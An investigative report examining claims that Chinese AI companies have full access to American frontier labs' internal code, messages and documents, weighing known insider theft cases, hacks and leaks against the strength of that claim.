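# Do Chinese AI Labs Have Full Access to American AI Labs' Internal Code, Messages and Documents?

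## What does the claim of full access say, and who makes it?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known American ones. They publish less of their research than they once did and guard the rest as trade secrets, a legal term for information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Since at least 2024, a number of investors, former employees and commentators have said that this protection does not work and that China has the secrets. Some mean only that a few spies probably work at these companies. Others claim much more, up to full access to the companies' internal code, messages and documents.

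This report examines the larger claim, which it calls "full access". Full access means that someone continuously reads nearly all of a lab's current code, staff messages and documents, and that the material reaches Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek or Alibaba. Copying one server two years ago would not count, nor would an intelligence service reading everything but passing none of it on to those companies.

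### What a frontier lab has to steal

The most famous asset is the model weights, the file of numbers that training produces. A model with a trillion of these numbers takes up one or two terabytes, so it fits on a portable drive. With only this file and the chips to run it, a rival could use the model, adapt it for its own purposes and remove the safety training. The rival would save the cost of the training run but wouldn't learn how to make the next model, and stolen weights lose value quickly because labs now replace their models every few months.

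To build that next model, a rival needs the training recipe, meaning the code, data choices, settings and know-how that go into training a model like the original. Parts of the recipe are very small. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of "algorithmic secrets" worth $100 million that may come to a few lines of code, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Warns of Chinese Espionage Threats*. Such a secret would fit in an email. It is worth so much because a lab may run hundreds of costly experiments to find out which of many plausible changes improves training.

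Source code overlaps with the recipe but covers far more, including software that spreads one training run over many thousands of chips and software that serves customers. Much of it is written for the lab's own hardware, so a Chinese company using other chips would have to rewrite a good deal of it. Research documents record experiments and plans. Failed experiments may be as valuable to a competitor as successful ones, because the competitor can avoid repeating them.

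Staff messages are the employees' internal chats. They show why the code looks as it does, and what the lab will release and when. They would also help an intelligence service recruit spies, because people complain to colleagues about money, managers and worries over family abroad.

A lab also holds customers' conversations with its chatbot, into which people paste contracts, unreleased software and medical questions. A rival lab could use these to learn what users want, and could train its own models on the chatbot's answers, which is called distillation. Distillation doesn't require access to the other company's internal systems, because anyone with an account can collect outputs. "Chat logs" can mean either these conversations or staff messages, but someone who has millions of customers' conversations may know nothing about how the lab trains its models.

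### Who in China would have it

"China has it" doesn't specify who in China has access. Chinese AI companies would want the recipe and the code most, since they compete with the American labs. The intelligence services, chiefly the Ministry of State Security, would want those too, along with customers' conversations and perhaps the means of sabotage. They also have a reason to share little with the companies, because each engineer who learns an American secret might give away the source. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to help the services but doesn't require the services to help companies.

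A third kind of holder is a person acting for himself, who wants a better job or material for a start-up. These categories can overlap. For example, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of stealing AI files to benefit both his own Chinese ventures and the Chinese state.

### A ladder of claims

People who argue about Chinese espionage often slide from a modest claim to an immodest one without noticing. It helps to set the claims out in order of how much they assert:

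1. People working for China try to get into the labs, or try to recruit someone who is already there.
2. Some spies are in place.
3. Particular secrets have gone to China.
4. The Chinese state has lasting access to some of a lab's systems.
5. Chinese AI companies can read nearly everything, and keep up to date. This is full access.

A state doesn't have to climb the rungs in order. Its two main routes are insiders and intrusion. An insider is an employee, contractor or supplier who misuses the access that comes with their work. Intrusion is unauthorised entry into the company's computer systems from outside. Hackers could stay in a network for years (rung 4) without the state having a spy at the company (rung 2).

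Evidence that establishes one rung does not establish the next. Suppose an engineer copies two hundred design files to a personal account and takes them to Beijing. That establishes rung 3 for those files. But the engineer's login stops working on the day he leaves, so he can't copy anything newer. To establish rung 4, an investigator would need a different kind of evidence, such as hostile software still running in the lab's network or a second insider who is still passing on material. Rung 5 would also require evidence from the Chinese end that the stream of material covered nearly the whole lab and that engineers at Chinese companies were reading it.

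### The lower rungs: attempts and spies

Attempts to infiltrate the labs are the best documented part of the subject, and the labs themselves report them. Anthropic filed a document with the US securities regulator before it listed its shares in November 2026. In it, the company wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of the same. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned in the filing that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Anthropic has first-hand knowledge of the attempts, and a company can be sued over what it says in such a filing. However, the quoted words don't name a country, and North Korea places remote workers in American firms under borrowed names on a large scale, so the applicants may not have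 been working for China.

Other attempts have been linked to China. *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes campaigns, identified by the security company Proofpoint, in which hackers impersonated prominent people and an Anthropic employee to approach AI experts, then tried to steal access to their cloud accounts. The targets were American policy researchers. Reading their email may reveal what Washington is planning on AI, but it doesn't give a hacker access to an AI lab's internal systems.

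Jacob Coxon makes the clearest claim about the second rung. Coxon worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026 over concerns that Anthropic and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026). A month later, he said he was 90% confident that there are Chinese spies in both companies. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reported the estimate in Malayalam on 7 October 2026 and tagged the report with the name of an American talk show, the PBD Podcast. Coxon added that China has the power to hack American AI companies and steal their information and technology, which is a claim about what China could do.

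Coxon's 90% estimate can be right even if very few employees are spies. Suppose a company has 5,000 people (a round number, for illustration), each with the same small, independent chance *p* of being a spy. The chance that the company has at least one spy is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5000, which reaches 90% when *p* is about one in 2,200. For a 90% chance that two such companies both have a spy, *p* must be about one in 1,700. So a person can accept Coxon's estimate while trusting nearly every employee, and still reject the claim of full access, because a lone spy sees roughly what one employee sees.

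How much does Coxon know? He has worked inside both companies, which few of the other speakers can say of even one. But he spent only four months at Anthropic, as he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, and researchers do not ordinarily see the files of the people who hunt for spies. In the same interview he said that there is "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" in the industry, which can help to justify pressing ahead. He does not, then, talk up the Chinese threat in order to hurry American labs along, and his estimate is a little more credible for it. It remains an estimate. (On 13 October, six days after the newspaper printed it, the FBI announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a conference room, a case that Leavy (2026), in *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage*, described.)

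Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had earlier written about AI risk for the US State Department, went further in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). Jeremie and Edouard Harris wrote there, "All of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated," meaning penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. "Penetrated" could describe a lab with one agent in the sales department or a lab whose whole network is being tapped, so the claim could belong on rung 2 or rung 4. The Harrises reached their judgement from outside the labs, and they were arguing for the government to take a larger part in securing frontier research. Neither fact makes them wrong, but showing that "almost certainly penetrated" means full access would take further evidence.

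### The middle: secrets already gone

In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, that China is known for "large-scale industrial espionage" and that companies like his are likely targets. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* reports that he also assumes foreign spies have already had some success in obtaining sensitive information. That puts him on the third rung, but only tentatively, since he spoke of an assumption and named no stolen secret.

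Of all the people quoted in this debate, Amodei is probably the best placed to know. He runs Anthropic, was vice-president of research at another lab and worked at Google Brain before that, according to his host in The Singju Post's transcript, *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). At the time, he also wanted Washington to help with security and put tighter limits on the sale of AI chips to China, which gave him some reason to stress the danger. He had an equally good reason not to tell customers that his own company was leaking secrets, so the two motives may roughly cancel out.

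If the most valuable secrets are only a few lines long, as he says, an employee can memorize one and leave without any security team noticing. That makes undetected theft quite plausible. But it also means there is less need to assume full access, because a Chinese lab could gain a good deal from a handful of leaked ideas without reading any staff messages.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed two months earlier, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that the labs treated security as an afterthought and were in effect handing their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party, and he predicted that they would leak decisive breakthroughs within one to two years unless they changed course. He had seen OpenAI's precautions and thought they were poor, so his essay is first-hand evidence of weak security there. His account of what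 China would take was inference, and much of it was forecast.

It is less clear what Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), claims. The line that circulates under his name is that secrecy "was always a delusion" because of the number of Chinese nationals on the staff of Google and OpenAI. It comes from the firm's own summary of a podcast episode, a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), posted on 13 April 2026, so the words may not be his. The number of Chinese nationals on staff is also weak evidence. It indicates how many people Chinese services might try to pressure, for instance through relatives at home, but not how many have yielded, and spies need not be Chinese nationals.

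Horowitz himself has argued from history. In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, he said that the Soviet Union obtained the design of the American atomic bomb, including the trigger mechanism, "exact part for part", despite all the classification. The history is broadly right, and it is a good argument that a determined state can get particular secrets out of a place with far more guards than any AI company. It is weaker support for any claim higher on the ladder. A few agents gave the Soviets a design that stayed useful for years, but much of what an AI lab knows is out of date within months, so a Chinese rival would need a steady supply. The history also doesn't show that secrecy was useless. The Soviets still had to build the bomb, and historians commonly estimate that espionage saved them a year or two.

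### The top rung

The plainest form of the claim of full access comes from Horowitz's partner, Marc Andreessen. On the first weekend of March 2024, he was arguing on X with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, over whether AI companies should publish their work. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) quotes a question from the argument, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" Andreessen took up the comparison and replied that if AI really was the new atomic bomb, the labs ought to have security to match, but they had the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese". He wrote that he assumed China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code, and ended, "The conclusion is obvious: OpenAI must be immediately nationalized."

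The words "nightly" and "all" put Andreessen's claim on the top rung, or close to it, since "China" could mean a ministry rather than a company. His stated grounds are the assumption itself and the poor security. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that he later explained he did not want the government to step in and had meant to show the folly of closed development. The post is therefore a *reductio*, which accepts Khosla's comparison of AI to the atomic bomb to show that it leads to an absurd conclusion. Andreessen could have assumed Chinese access for that purpose without checking whether it was real. He also has known business interests in the debate, as his firm invests in AI and campaigns for open models, and if China already has everything, American companies gain little by withholding their research.

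Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time, added that "it would certainly be easy for a state actor to steal their IP". He did not say that any theft had happened, though people have cited his remark as agreement with Andreessen.

Later security assessments partly support Musk. Mehta (2026) reported in December, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, judged that OpenAI and Anthropic fall well short of the security needed to stop a state like China. Weak security makes every level of access more likely, but it doesn't show which level China has reached.

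The further these speakers are from the labs' own records, the more they claim. Anthropic, which can consult its records, reports attempts. Its chief executive assumes some thefts have happened, and a former researcher at two labs is fairly sure there are spies. The claim that everything is downloaded nightly came from an investor who is not known to have seen any lab's security records. None of these people has publicly offered direct evidence of full access. The pattern could arise even if the claim were true, because a company that had found a foreign service reading all its files would have strong reasons to keep quiet, while outsiders are freer to talk. But being free to talk doesn't mean they have seen any evidence.

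China's government denies American charges of hacking in much the same words each time. Its foreign ministry and embassies say that China opposes all forms of cyberattack, that the charges are groundless, and that the accusers have produced no proof. The ministry gave this reply when the US Treasury disclosed a breach in December 2024. Beijing also regularly says that American agencies hack Chinese targets. These denials cover theft from AI labs but don't address any particular case. Beijing would issue them whether it had full access, a few spies or nothing, so they hardly change the odds that the claim of full access is true.

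## What have insiders taken from American AI companies?

The fullest public record of an insider stealing from an American AI company comes from the trial of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Ding wrote software that helped graphics processors run AI workloads in Google's data centres. The files he took, like his work, concerned the infrastructure that models run on rather than the models themselves.

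### Two thousand pages from Google

According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The March 2024 indictment describes how he pasted text from Google's files into the Notes program on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Security software that looks for copies of known files can easily miss a new file with the same contents.

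The pages described the architecture of Google's custom AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and of its systems built on graphics processors. They also covered the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer, and SmartNIC, a network card that Google designed to move data quickly inside these machines. Google had meant some of the chip designs to give it an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

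The Justice Department's list of stolen material includes no model weights and no training recipe for any specific model. The files would help with building a large training cluster, a hard engineering problem that Chinese companies face. But much of the material was specific to Google's own chips. A Taiwanese manufacturer makes those chips, and US export rules bar it from making comparable ones for Chinese customers.

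Ding was involved with two Chinese companies. In June 2022, a few weeks after the copying began, he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a young technology company, which the indictment identifies as Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology. It offered him about 100,000 yuan a month (roughly $15,000), and he spent the following winter in China helping it raise money. By early 2023, he was also setting up his own AI company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Neither company is a leading developer of AI models, and prosecutors did not name DeepSeek, Alibaba or any of their main Chinese competitors as a recipient. The department's summary of the trial describes plans and sales pitches but mentions no working machine built from the files.

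Google first noticed Ding's uploads in early December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement saying that he had deleted the material. About a week later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared before investors in Beijing in November as the head of Zhisuan. It locked his laptop, searched its network logs and discovered that he had been copying files for a year. Security cameras had also recorded a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home in January 2024 and arrested him in March.

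The first upload went undiscovered for nineteen months, which gives some support to the suspicion that China has wide access to American labs. The trial judge later described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If a feeble theft can go unnoticed for that long at Google, which has one of the larger security departments in the industry, a trained thief might avoid detection for much longer.

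But two thousand pages are a very small part of what Google has. Two of its engineers, Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg, wrote in 2016 that the company's main code repository held about two billion lines. At fifty lines to a page, that is forty million pages, or twenty thousand times what Ding took, not counting documents or staff messages. Ding presumably chose pages worth more than average, so the ratio understates the value of what he copied. It still gives an idea of how much one employee would have to copy, and keep copying, to provide anything close to full access.

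### Was Ding working for the Chinese state?

In January 2026, after an eleven-day trial, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents, whereas a private beneficiary is enough for theft of trade secrets.

Prosecutors had some evidence of a link between Ding and the Chinese state. He had applied for a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of the programs Chinese authorities use to attract skilled people from abroad, and had written that he wanted to help China reach international standards in computing power. According to the US Department of Justice, he also intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government by working on an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

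Reuters reported that on 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts but let the seven theft counts stand. He ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit China's government. The ruling concerns Ding's state of mind, so it doesn't establish that no official ever saw the files. But it removes the only conviction that tied a theft from an American AI company to the Chinese state. Ding wanted to be rich and important in Shanghai and used Google's documents to pursue that. Founders in China routinely tell officials that their companies will serve the nation, so such promises alone don't show that a founder is working for the state.

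Each remaining count carries up to ten years in prison. The court had set sentencing for 1 September 2026, and by October Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Defendants can ordinarily appeal only after sentencing, so the court had presumably sentenced him by then.

On 19 October, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, two funds that MiraclePlus manages, and a company that one of the funds owns. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant stakes in them. MiraclePlus runs a programme for founders and backs many young technology companies, so it could in principle have passed Google's designs to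 others. The sanctions law covers those who benefit from a significant theft or support it, however, and an investor can do either without distributing the stolen files. (The same article still describes Ding as convicted of economic espionage, two months after the judge had thrown out those counts.)

### The recorder at OpenAI

OpenAI's best-known insider case involves private conversations between executives. On 30 September 2026, the company's specialists in finding hidden surveillance equipment searched an executive conference room in San Francisco and found a recorder plugged into the back of a television and hidden in toilet paper. Someone had installed it about two days earlier and encrypted its contents, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). People using the room often discussed unpublished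 research, product plans and dealings with governments.

OpenAI identified one of its engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, as the person who had planted the listening device. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had joined in July 2025 after five years at Meta and worked on OpenAI's platform for AI agents. Cameras had recorded him near the conference room about six times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that he had also asked a workplace software tool about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. The FBI alleges that from 24 September he used his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build and encrypt an audio recorder.

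On 5 October, he went back into the room and looked behind the television, where a newly installed camera filmed him. Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, treats this as a continuing breakdown in security, because OpenAI said it had restricted his access between the discovery and his arrest. That may be right, but OpenAI may have had reasons not to cut off all his access at once. It was coordinating his dismissal with the FBI during those days, and the visit provided some of the best evidence against him. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October.

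Alfozan is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations, not with espionage or theft of trade secrets. The charge carries a maximum of five years in prison. The criminal complaint does not explain what he wanted the recordings for. OpenAI said it had seen no sign that he improperly viewed or removed customer data, source code or model weights, ABC News reported. That statement does not mention research documents, staff messages or the conversations he allegedly recorded.

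Prosecutors have since alleged a larger operation. In a November court filing, they said investigators had found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, at least one with representatives of a foreign government, along with AI-made transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. Focal News, a small local outlet, reported that many of the discussions "may contain trade secrets" in *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The hidden recorder was in place for only about two days, so if the allegation is right, Alfozan may well have recorded in other ways for longer without anyone noticing.

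If he was spying, it may have been for Saudi Arabia. He had frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, whom prosecutors did not name, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), which covered a judge's first order, on 19 October, to hold him without bail. The royal told him in May that Saudi Arabia needed him more than America did, and he agreed. After his arrest, his wife and infant son flew to Saudi Arabia on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had bought, prosecutors allege in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The Saudi consulate offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount. The offer is weaker evidence of spying than it may seem, because the kingdom has for years paid bail for its citizens in America, including students accused of ordinary crimes. But some of them then disappeared,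 so the offer does bear on whether he would turn up for trial.

Judge Alex Tse released Alfozan on 24 November on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that their investigation was continuing. The next day they asked the court to send him back to jail, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) gave the hearing date as 3 December. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to a Chinese news report,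 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

Nobody has connected the case with China, but the alleged method is relevant to how much a single insider can learn. A man with an engineer's login at the company allegedly decided that he needed a microphone. An obvious explanation is that his login did not show him what the executives knew. If so, a Chinese intelligence service with one well-placed engineer at OpenAI would face the same limit and would need several agents or a way into the network to come near full access.

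### Secrets for American rivals, Iran and a car company

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. It alleged that Li had copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, to a personal device in July, days before resigning, and that he had by then accepted a job at OpenAI. The company noticed within about three weeks. A federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI while the case went on. In September, xAI sued OpenAI too, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff in order to obtain secrets, and OpenAI replied that it had no interest in other labs' trade secrets.

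The alleged destination was another American lab in the same part of California. American labs often hire from each other, and new employees know their last employer's methods, some of which they can legally use. A Chinese company might therefore be able to learn what xAI was doing from a source at a competitor that had hired from xAI, without having a source at xAI itself.

In February 2026, US prosecutors charged three engineers in California with stealing trade secrets and sending some to Iran. Two were sisters, Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali, who had worked at Google, and the third was Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, who worked at another chip designer. They allegedly took hundreds of files, including material on the security of mobile phone processors. Google's internal systems flagged Samaneh Ghandali's activity in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. Prosecutors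 say that the couple then began photographing screens, and that Samaneh took about two dozen pictures of her husband's work computer the night before a trip to Iran that December. Photographing screens leaves hardly any trace in a company's logs, but it is slow and useless for stealing model weights.

In an earlier case, Xiaolang Zhang, an engineer on Apple's self-driving car project, resigned in 2018 to join the Chinese electric-car maker XPeng. Apple found that he had downloaded a large amount of data just before leaving and called the FBI, which arrested him at San Jose airport on his way to China. He pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets. XPeng denied receiving any of them.

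| Person and company | What was taken | For whom | How long it went on | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google (guilty of theft; appealing) | Over 2,000 pages on chips, networking and data-centre software | His own start-up and another young Chinese company | About a year of copying, undiscovered for 19 months | Google, after a later upload and news of his investor pitch |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI (unproven) | Recordings of meetings | Not established | Two days for the hidden recorder; possibly longer by other means | OpenAI, in a sweep of the room |
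| Xuechen Li, xAI (civil suit) | Files about Grok | Allegedly OpenAI | Days | xAI, within about three weeks |
| The Ghandali sisters and Khosravi, Google and another company (charged) | Hundreds of files, including phone-processor security | Allegedly sent to Iran; recipient unclear | At least several months | Google's security systems |
| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple (pleaded guilty) | Circuit-board designs and other car files | A job at XPeng, which denied receiving them | Days | Apple, after he resigned |

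No case in the table involves model weights, and investigators did not find a continuing supply of current material to a leading Chinese AI company in any of them. In the Ding, Li and Zhang cases, each insider took material before leaving for a better job. Their access ended with their employment, or soon would have.

The people who were caught can tell us only so much about insider theft in general. Companies look hardest at staff who resign, because a resignation gives them a reason to check the logs, so the known cases will include many leavers. An agent who plans to stay for ten years and reads only what the job requires would not prompt such a check, and could carry the important points out in his memory. Companies may also prefer to dismiss a suspect quietly rather than explain to customers and investors what went missing. The known cases therefore show that insiders have taken particular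 secrets to China, but there are probably other thefts that nobody outside the companies has heard about.

Still, an undetected agent is unlikely to provide full access. The more he copies, the more likely the company is to notice him, and if he copies little enough to be safe, he cannot deliver nearly everything. Full access through insiders would require many such agents on different teams, all undetected for years, or a systems administrator with unusually wide permissions. The administrator is more plausible, but no known case resembles this scenario.

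### Does a large Chinese-born staff mean many spies?

Ding was a Chinese national, and some people draw conclusions about the whole workforce from cases like his. The best-known version of this argument is a remark attributed to Ben Horowitz that secrecy is a delusion at companies with many Chinese employees. The premise that there are many Chinese employees is sound. MacroPolo, a research centre that classified AI researchers by the country of their first degree, estimated that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions came from China, slightly more than from the United States.

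China's 2017 National Intelligence Law gives real grounds for concern about insiders. Article 7 requires citizens and organisations to support and assist the country's intelligence work, and Article 14 lets the intelligence services ask them for help. A Chinese citizen at an American lab who receives such a request has no independent court in China to challenge it in. But the law covers fewer people than many assume. China does not recognise dual nationality, so a Chinese-born engineer who has become an American is no longer a citizen under Chinese law. The services were also recruiting abroad before 2017, and the law formalised a power they already had in practice.

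Pressure through relatives is probably more effective, since Chinese authorities can reach a family in Chengdu whatever the engineer's citizenship. Chinese agents have used this method in America. In a case tried in Brooklyn in 2023, they had flown a former official's elderly father from China to New Jersey to press his son to go home and face charges. That case involved a fugitive rather than technology, but an officer could apply the same pressure to get source code. The Justice Department's account of Ding includes no such threat, and he seems to have acted without pressure.

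Chinese intelligence services have also singled out Chinese-born engineers. In 2017, Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Ministry of State Security, arranged for a Chinese-born engineer at GE Aviation to give a paid talk at a university in Nanjing, then asked him for technical files on jet engines. By then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI, and he helped draw Xu to Belgium, where police arrested Xu in 2018. An American court later sentenced Xu to twenty years in prison.

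A lab with many Chinese-born employees does not necessarily have many spies. If a lab has 1,500 Chinese-born staff and one in a thousand works for a Chinese intelligence service, the expected number of spies is 1.5. (The staff size and the rate are invented for illustration, and nobody outside the services knows the true rate.) Such a lab probably has at least one spy, as Jacob Coxon believes OpenAI and Anthropic do. For the expected number to be ten, about one in 150 would have to be recruited, and the size of the staff is no reason to think that many have been. At the rate of one in a thousand, an employer who dismissed all 1,500 would lose about a thousand honest people for each spy removed.

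Dismissing them would not stop China from recruiting insiders either. Intelligence services pick agents for their access and their weaknesses, and debt or resentment can be as useful as relatives in China. Kevin Mallory, an American-born former CIA officer who was short of money, sold secrets to Chinese intelligence after a recruiter approached him on LinkedIn. Recent technology cases also involve people of varied backgrounds, including the Saudi at OpenAI, the three engineers charged over Iran, and an Israeli citizen in Arizona. The Israeli pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor designs, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*, though nothing links that theft to an AI lab.

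In November 2018, the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and related crimes with a link to China. *MIT Technology Review* reviewed 77 of its cases in December 2021. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage, but only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the law that prosecutors later used against Ding. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. The figure was low partly because accused hackers remained out of reach in China and some cases were still open, but several prosecutions of scientists in America also failed on their merits.

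Prosecutors charged Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, with hiding his ties to a Chinese university. An FBI agent admitted at the trial that he had used false information about Hu. The jury deadlocked, and the judge acquitted Hu in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022. A jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, on four counts, but the trial judge threw out three and an appeals court overturned the fourth. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative, the programme behind these cases, in February 2022, conceding that it had fed a perception of bias.

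These scientists were mostly accused of leaving information off grant and disclosure forms, not of copying secrets, so their acquittals don't show that theft by insiders is rare. The China Initiative also had successes, including Xu's conviction. Its failures suggest that investigators who start from a person's connection with China can easily mistake ordinary academic life for espionage. Even in the Ding case, where the theft was clear, prosecutors ultimately could not prove their allegations about the Chinese government.

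Suspicion can also drive researchers away. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities for a 2023 paper and found that about six in ten had considered leaving the country. But the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found that of 100 top Chinese AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. A researcher who does move to a Chinese company may break no law, and brings years of experience that a spy couldn't get by copying documents.

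A lab that worries about insiders can learn more from conduct than from birthplace. Ding had an undisclosed job as chief executive of a Chinese company, and a colleague scanned his badge for him while he was away. Either fact would have justified a search of his uploads, regardless of his nationality. Screening by origin can also do greater harm, as America found with Qian Xuesen, who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950, officials revoked his security clearance because they suspected him of communist sympathies. They kept him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the programme that built the country's first ballistic missiles.

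## What have outsiders reached inside the labs, and what leaked by accident?

In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their latest technology and stole details of how it worked. This is the incident closest to the claim about staff messages, though no one has said an insider was involved. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, and The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) carries the Times's full account.

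### The OpenAI staff forum

Two people who knew about the incident said anonymously that the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models, and so did not reach the model weights or source code. The article mentions OpenAI's "internal messaging systems", which could mean that the hacker read private chats too, but the only stolen material it describes came from the forum.

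A forum like this is a good target for theft because researchers explain their work to colleagues there in plain language, and a rival could learn something useful from one post without seeing any code. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so some posts may have discussed that model before competitors knew much about it. But nobody has said how many posts the hacker copied or how long the access lasted, and most of what the hacker learned would be of little use to a rival today.

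OpenAI's executives told staff about the hack at a company meeting in April 2023. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, adds that they also told the board. They did not tell the public or the FBI. According to the two sources, this was because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and because the executives thought the hacker was acting privately, not for a foreign state.

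That belief may have been right, since most hackers work for themselves or for criminal gangs. But private hackers can also sell to governments. Files leaked in February 2024 showed that I-Soon, a Shanghai company, sold hacking services and stolen data to Chinese police and intelligence offices. The FBI might have recognised such a connection where OpenAI could not. The executives have never published their evidence about the hacker, so Chinese involvement remains possible, but no public evidence suggests it.

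Some employees worried that China could do what this hacker had done. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later accused the labs of handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party, sent OpenAI's board a memo after the breach. He argued that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI told the Times that it had not fired him over his concerns and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

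The public learned of the breach about fifteen months after the staff did, and only because people who knew about it talked. Other labs may have had similar breaches that nobody has disclosed.

Meta's model weights also leaked that spring, without a break-in. Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, where anyone in China could download them. Meta published the weights of its next models itself, so the leak harmed it less than a similar one would have harmed OpenAI.

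In 2024, hackers with a suspected link to China targeted OpenAI's staff. OpenAI disclosed that October that the group, known as SweetSpecter, had posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and sent malicious attachments to employees' work and personal addresses. It said its defences had stopped the messages before they reached any work inbox. By that account the attempt failed, which puts it on the lowest rung of the ladder of claims, but OpenAI is the only source for the failure.

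### Customers' names from a supplier

In November 2025, an intruder copied data about OpenAI's customers from Mixpanel, a company that measured how people used OpenAI's website for developers. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, rough locations, account numbers and browser types among the copied data. The intruder got no chats, passwords or payment details. Mixpanel noticed the theft on 9 November and gave OpenAI a copy of the stolen data on 25 November, and OpenAI told the public the next day. OpenAI did not name a culprit, and it stopped using Mixpanel.

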